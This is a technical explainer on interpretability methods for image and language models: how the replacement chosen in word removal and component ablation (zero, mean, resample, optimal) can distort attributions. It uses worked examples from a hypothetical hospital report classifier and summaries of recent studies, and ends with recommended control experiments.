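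A high score means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The software then maps how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

As Bacha and George added a red square to more of the training images, the network recognised fewer sheep in images without the square, and the maps gave the square more importance. This is some evidence that the square's importance in the maps depended on what the network had learned, and not just on how conspicuous a red square is.

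They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10 by keeping only part of a training image, replacing the rest with the average colour, then training for one more step. Keeping the map's top-ranked 20 per cent of pixels reduced the loss on the test image by 0.16 more than keeping a random 20 per cent. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer clear at 70 per cent. They calculated their margins of error as if the 1,000 pairs of images were independent, but the pairs involve only 50 test images, so the true margins are probably wider.

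Bacha and George's claim that methods which analyse only the test image cannot detect an absent square holds for their Grad-CAM map but not for every method, because the empty corner is still part of the input. If the engineer adds the square to the misclassified sheep and the prediction changes from "cow" to "sheep", she has detected the shortcut without the training data. She could also use the image with the square as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which would assign the effect of the square's absence to the empty corner. Both tests require her to know what to add, and one way to find out is to trace the prediction to the training images.

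## Removing words from text and components from a network

Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to sort written scan reports into "urgent" and "routine". The engineer can remove words to find out which ones the model relies on, or switch off parts of the network to find out which ones contribute to its classification. In both cases she has to replace what she removes with something else, and the replacement can affect the model just as a black square affects an image classifier.

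### What takes the place of a word

Suppose the model gives "No evidence of tumour in the left lung" an "urgent" probability of 0.05. Deleting "No" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and the probability rises to, say, 0.90. Deleting "tumour" leaves "No evidence of in the left lung", which no radiologist would write, so part of any change in the probability may come from the broken grammar. Deletion also moves every later token (a word or piece of a word in the model's input) to a new position.

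*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing words. The table adds a sixth, the made-up string that Sridhar and colleagues used for exam questions.

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it changes besides the word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | Only real words remain | Length, later positions and often grammar |
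| A mask token, the symbol for a hidden word | Length and positions | Adds a symbol that the task's training data did not contain |
| Zeros in place of the token's numbers | Length and positions | Adds an input that matches no word |
| A made-up string | The place of the word in the sentence | Adds a strange word, which may have more tokens than the original |
| Blocked attention, so that other tokens cannot read the word | Length and positions | Creates a gap that the model may never have met |
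| An average over likely words | Fluent text | The context may bring the word back |

The last option, called marginalising, uses a second language model to estimate which words $w$ could fill position $i$:

$$f(x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x \text{ with } w \text{ at } i).$$

Suppose the likely openings are "No" (70 per cent), "Some" (20 per cent) and "Clear" (10 per cent), with "urgent" probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.95. The weighted average is 0.29, so "No" lowers the score by 0.24, compared with 0.85 under deletion. The results differ because marginalising compares the report with a typical one, while deletion compares it with a report of a tumour. Marginalising shares inpainting's weakness. If the next sentence says "The lungs are clear", the second model will probably put "No" back, and the word will look unimportant.

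A long medical term may consist of several tokens. If the tool removes one at a time, the model may recognise the term from the others, and every token will get a low score. The engineer should therefore remove whole words or phrases.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers often score explanations of text with two measures. Let $E$ be the words that an explanation selects, $x_E$ the text with only those words, $x_{\setminus E}$ the text without them, and $\hat y$ the class the model predicts for the full text. Then

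$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_E)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\setminus E})_{\hat y}.$$

If the model gives a report a probability of 0.90 for "urgent", 0.80 when only "mass" remains and 0.35 when only "mass" is missing, the sufficiency of "mass" is 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80) and its comprehensiveness is 0.55 (0.90 − 0.35). A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues average sufficiency over texts that keep 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, and comprehensiveness over texts that lose the same shares. Keeping 5 per cent of a 40-word report leaves two words, which no longer resemble a report. These scores are points on insertion and deletion curves, so the choice of replacement can distort them in the same way.

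Hooker and colleagues objected that when an input is unfamiliar, it is hard to tell whether the model is responding to the lost information or to the change itself. Hase and colleagues consider this argument too weak when the aim is to explain one trained model, because the tool replaced the words and the model responded, so the cause is clear. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output also depends on the random starting weights and on training settings that nobody meant to explain.

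When a tool measures a word's attribution by replacing it with a mask token, the result depends on how the network scores the mask. In a model that classifies single words as positive or negative, masking the only word always produces the same input, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a score of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. The attribution of "great" is then 0.05 in the first network and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. The ranking of words within each network does not change, because the tool subtracts the same mask score from every word's score. In longer texts the ranking may change, since the effect of a mask token can depend on the words around it.

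Their remedy resembles training an image classifier on images with missing patches. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words and has the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing words. It helped far more than choosing a better replacement for the removed words. However, the explanations describe the retrained model rather than the original. And because the training removes words at random, while a tool keeps the most important ones, a text reduced to three diagnoses may still be unlike anything the model was trained on.

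Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the sets of words with the best scores. With equal computing budgets, only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search, while LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. Random search is a stronger baseline than a random ranking because it tries many sets of words and keeps the best. The result is also partly circular because Parallel Local Search optimises the score used to judge it, as some of the image methods did.

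The same choices arise when a large model answers a question from several documents in its prompt. The engineer can hold the answer $y$ fixed and measure how much its log-probability falls without document $j$:

$$s_j = \log p(y \mid \text{all documents}) - \log p(y \mid \text{all except } j).$$

If two documents contain the same fact, both scores may be close to zero, as with the marker and the tumour. Deleting the second of five documents also renumbers the rest, so an answer that cites "document 4" can become less likely even if the deleted text was irrelevant. Replacing the document with an unrelated one of similar length keeps the numbering, although the new text may also affect the answer.

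### Attributions for a model with nothing to explain

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for the tools' own biases by training models on noise. Each input was a sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, with a random label. They trained two language models, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, ten times each with different seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance.

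They then recorded the top-scored token in each of 1,000 test sequences. If the tools were unbiased and the models had learned nothing, each of the 20 positions should hold the top token about equally often, but the top tokens clustered. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave the top score far more often to tokens at the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients' top tokens were spread more evenly over the positions, but were more often full stops than commas.

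To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$ of top tokens, Kamp and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q),$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap, if the logarithms have base 2. A tool that always chose the first of 20 positions would be 0.92 away from an even spread. The table gives the distance from an even spread for the sequences of full stops and commas.

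| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

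This distance combines the effects of the method and the model, so they add two more. One is the average distance between training runs with different seeds, and the other is the average distance between one method and the other five on the same type of model. Together, the three help to locate the source of a preference:

| Pattern | Distance between seeds | Distance from an even spread | Distance between methods | Likely source |
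|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every method favours the first token in every run | Low | High | Low | The model |
| One method favours the first token in every run | Low | High for that method | High for that method | The method |
| The favoured position changes from run to run | High | Low once the runs are pooled | Varies | The seed |

In practice, the sources of bias mix. ModernBERT usually had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens, so neither model was better overall. When the methods were compared by position, the plain gradient differed most from the others in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

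The data from Kamp and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that the bias probably comes from the methods and not from the models. A model trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may depend more on the first token than on the others. Methods can also differ because they measure different things. And if five methods are close to an even spread, a sixth that is far from those five will also be far from an even spread, so the reported link between unusual and biased explanations partly results from how the two are measured.

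The study also considers only which token ranks first, not the size of its score. For the sequences of unique punctuation marks, the average sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly changed the output. A tool ranks some token first even when no token matters. Before interpreting the top word, the engineer should therefore check that removing it changes the output more than removing a random word does.

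In a second experiment, the models were trained to detect statements about causes. Each text had three sentences, either all describing a cause or none doing so, and appeared in all six possible orders. A tool that followed only the content would pick each position equally often. With BERT, the attributions slightly favored the last sentence, especially in texts without a cause. The engineer can run this check on her own reports wherever sentence order doesn't affect the meaning.

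### Switching off part of a network

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, from which later components read. To find out what one component does, researchers replace its output and see how the model's answers change. There are four common replacements:

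- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which assumes that later layers treat zero as neutral.
- Mean ablation uses the average output over a set of inputs, which assumes that later layers can handle the average.
- Resample ablation uses the output from another input. The value is real, but it carries information about the wrong input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage.

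The three invented heads below show how much the choice matters. Half the reports are urgent, and the report classifier's log-odds for "urgent" should be 2 for urgent reports and −2 for routine ones. Let $h$ be the head's output and $s$ the correct log-odds. In the examples with heads A and C, other parts of the network supply $s$.

- Head A always outputs 5, and a later layer subtracts 5, so the log-odds are $s + h - 5$.
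- Head B outputs 7 for urgent reports and 3 for routine ones, and the log-odds are $h - 5$.
- Head C outputs 1 or −1 at random, and the log-odds are $s + 5(h^2 - 1)$.

The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss, in nats.

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, constant | 1.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, carries the answer | 2.38 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C, only the size matters | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |

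Head A outputs 5 for every report. Setting it to zero lowers all the log-odds by 5, and the model then classifies every report as routine. An engineer who used only zero ablation would wrongly conclude that the head detects urgent reports. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which is also 5, so nothing changes. Both results are correct, because the network needs the constant but the head adds no information about the report. Mean ablation can fail too, as it does for head C, because that head's average output is zero, a value that never occurs in normal use.

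Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the optimal constant for a component $A$ as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{A \leftarrow a}(X),\, Y\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $f_{A \leftarrow a}$ is the model with the component's output fixed at $a$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the current input can do less damage. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't beat the best constant. A randomly drawn value has an average loss equal to the average over many constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The argument doesn't cover resampling from a matched prompt, because that value may share information with the original.

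Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from random replacements to "spoofing", meaning that the replacement gives later layers false information. Resampling head B increases the loss by 1.00, of which 0.57 comes from losing the answer and 0.43 from supplying a wrong answer half the time.

No formula gives the best constant, but stochastic gradient descent reportedly finds good ones. The best constant depends on the data. If only 10 per cent of reports were urgent, the best constant for head B would be 2.8, because it gives log-odds of −2.2, which match that frequency. The ablated model would then classify every report as routine and be right 90 per cent of the time. Optimal ablation therefore measures what the component adds beyond the best fixed guess on that dataset.

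### Circuits under different ablations

A circuit is a set of components that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether conclusions about circuits hold when the ablation method changes. They studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models with up to four billion parameters. One of their attribution methods, EAP-IG, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to components. It scores each component by multiplying an averaged gradient by the change in the component's output between a prompt and an altered version of that prompt. A task's circuit contained the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent for at least half of 1,000 examples.

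They switched off each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from an equally large random set of components of the same types:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If the intact model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the two ablations reduce this to 70 and 25 per cent, the necessity is 0.5. Another measure, the specificity gap, is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

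| Circuits found with EAP-IG | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The type of ablation made little difference to these averages. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did much more damage than removing random components, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much. So even if a task needs a circuit, the circuit may not be specific to that task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they had few neurons in common from one example to the next.

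In Gemma 2 2B, a typical example's addition circuit contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. That left too few blocks outside the circuit for a random control of the same size and type, so the circuit's necessity in that model is hard to interpret.

The attribution method mattered more than the ablation. Li and Subramani also used RelP, a relative of LRP, and measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. An engineer can therefore predict a circuit's components better from the tool that produced it than from the task.

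van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found that the replacement can matter a great deal when researchers use it to search for the circuit, and not only to test a finished one. They studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula, and searched for small sets of components that could produce a given operator while everything else stayed ablated. For the logarithm, the search found 50 components with mean values and 84 with resampled ones, when both searches aimed for accuracy. With mean values, the circuit ranked the logarithm first in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the intact model. A circuit that does twice as well as the model it is meant to explain may owe some of its success to the replacement values.

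They also ablated all the components under study, which should have destroyed the behaviour. But for addition, when they replaced the components' values with resampled ones, the right operator was still among the model's top three choices 99 per cent of the time. The test can't identify which components produce the behaviour if the behaviour survives when all of them are ablated.

### Compensation by other components

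When researchers ablate a component, later components often seem to make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The measured damage is then smaller than the ablated component's direct contribution. One possible cause is a backup component that switches on when the original is removed. Another is a component that was already counteracting the original and stops when there is nothing left to counteract.

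The two invented models below show the same damage for different reasons. The numbers are the margins between the right and wrong answers as the main component's signal falls. In both models, the main component adds 4 to the margin at full strength.

| | Full signal | Half signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a counterweight | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| With a backup that starts only at zero | 4 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

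Complete removal lowers the margin by 2 in both models. Halving the signal lowers it by 1 in the model with the counterweight and by 2 in the model with the backup, so partial removal can distinguish the two explanations.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran such tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. They paired each statement $x$ with a version $x'$ that differed only in the asserted fact. If $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are a component's values for the pair, replacing its value with $v$ amounts to a dose of

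$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component's value unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and a dose of −1 replaces it with its value for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of $2 \times 4.5/(-1) = -9$, which pushes the neuron far beyond its value for the false statement. The false statement gets a dose of +9, which exaggerates its signal. Mean ablation is gentler, but its dose is still large when the two values in a pair are close together. If they are 4.7 and 4.6 and the mean over the data is 4.4, the dose for the first statement is −5. An average over all statements therefore mixes very different interventions.

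In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose for these neurons and measured how the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$ changed. Between doses of −1 and 1, most followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Of 81 components that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 predicted the results at −0.5 and 0.5 fairly well, which suggests a gradual response rather than a sudden switch.

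The evidence comes from one task and from components whose weights link them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out real backups. In GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires choosing between two names, the intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

The smaller drop after ablation correctly measures the effect of removing the component. It misleads the engineer only if she reads it as the component's direct contribution.

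### Patching a dormant pathway

Researchers also intervene on directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. They run the model on one input, record the activations' value along the direction, and insert that value into a run on another input. If the answer changes to match the first input, they conclude that the direction carries the information. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, cite a 2023 result by Makelov and colleagues that this intervention can change the answer through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use for the task.

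Suppose a layer has three units, and the output is $x_1 + 2x_3$. Unit $x_1$ carries the answer, $x_2$ is a copy that later layers ignore, and $x_3$ is always zero in normal use. An urgent report gives $(1, 1, 0)$ and an output of 1, and a routine report gives $(-1, -1, 0)$ and an output of −1. An engineer patches the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ from the urgent report into the routine one. The two reports differ along this direction only because of $x_2$, but the patch spreads the difference over both $x_2$ and $x_3$. The result is $(-1, 0, 1)$, and the output is $-1 + 2 = 1$, the same as for the urgent report.

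The patch changes the answer although neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ normally helps to produce it. Patching $x_2$ alone has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching $x_3$ alone has no effect because it is zero for both reports. In a real network, the engineer would make the same check by splitting the direction into a part that later layers don't use and a part that they do, then patching the second part alone. If that has no effect, the original result came from a combination that the model doesn't use. According to Ahmad and colleagues, other researchers dispute the interpretation of Makelov and colleagues' result, so a dormant pathway is worth testing for, but the possibility of one doesn't justify dismissing every patch.

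### A perturbation of the same size

Replacing a component's output also changes the residual stream, and a network may be sensitive to any change of that size at that point. Kousar and Zia tested this in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba mixers, which process patches in sequence.

Mean ablation adds $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the stream, where $x$ is the block's output and $\bar x$ is its average. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If $\Delta$ is $(3, 0, -1, 0)$, a shuffled version might be $(0, -1, 0, 3)$. It has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer removes what the block computed. The content effect is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the shuffled one.

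In the smallest MambaVision model, one attention block looked more important than any other because ablating it lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled versions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.29 points. The block's high rank therefore reflects its sensitive position and the large size of the change, and is not evidence of what the block computes.

To compare models, they scaled the content effects $C_b$ by the damage $d_b$ from the real ablations, with a correction $v_b$ for sampling noise:

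$$R^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_b d_b^2}\,\sum_b \max(0,\; C_b^2 - v_b).$$

| Model | Average damage per block, in points | Content share, $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision, small to large | 0.34, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.42, 0.25 |
| Swin-T, attention only | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small, attention only | 2.10 | 0.91 |

A high $R$ doesn't always mean that the blocks' content matters, because squaring $C_b$ discards its sign. In DeiT-Small's first layer, real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points, while the shuffled versions caused a drop of 10.1. That layer adds a lot to the model's $R$, but its contribution reflects the harm done by shuffling. Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally quiet, so the control can be out-of-distribution as well. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels but leaves all magnitudes unchanged. For the smallest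 MambaVision model, this control gave nearly the same overall result.

Resampling typically changes a component's output more than mean ablation does. Two random outputs typically differ by about $\sqrt2$ times as much as one output differs from the average, so resampling can do more damage for that reason alone.

Removing blocks one at a time also understated their combined effect. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model lowered its score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffling the changes for all six blocks lowered the score by 7.8 points, even when blocks in the same stage of the network shared a shuffle so that their changes stayed aligned. The content of these blocks matters, but the others make up for most of the loss when only one is removed.

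### Controls to run

For words, the engineer can start with 200 reports and two ways of removing a word, such as blocking attention to it and deleting it. In each report, she uses both methods to remove the word the tool ranks first, then ten random words one at a time, chosen from the same part of the report and of the same kind, such as nouns. This takes 4,400 runs, plus 200 on the complete reports. If removing the top word changes the score no more than removing the random ones does, she has no reason to interpret it. If the two methods give different results, she should read some of the altered reports, since deleting a word may have changed a sentence's meaning.

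Before testing a single head, she should ablate all the components that her search may choose from and confirm that the model can no longer sort the reports. She can then test a head that seems to respond to "No" as follows:

1. Ablate it with its mean and with values resampled from other reports. If only zero ablation does damage, the head probably supplies a constant.
2. Compare the damage with that from at least 19 random heads in the same layer or nearby ones, so that the p-value can reach 0.05.
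3. Add shuffled changes of the same size at the same place, using about ten shuffles. In Swin-T, one shuffle suggested a content effect of 1.65 points for the first block, but the average over ten was only 0.32.
4. Measure the damage on an unrelated task, such as copying a sentence. If the model fails at that too, the head isn't specific to sorting reports.
5. Move the head's output halfway towards its value for a matched report without "No", then all the way. A sudden change between the two suggests a backup or a threshold.
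6. If the head does little alone, ablate it together with similar heads, and compare this with equally large, aligned changes to the same group.

The tests against random networks described earlier also apply to component scores. For a circuit, the engineer should repeat the search with a second attribution method, because a set of components that only one method finds may reflect that method more than how the model reads "No".
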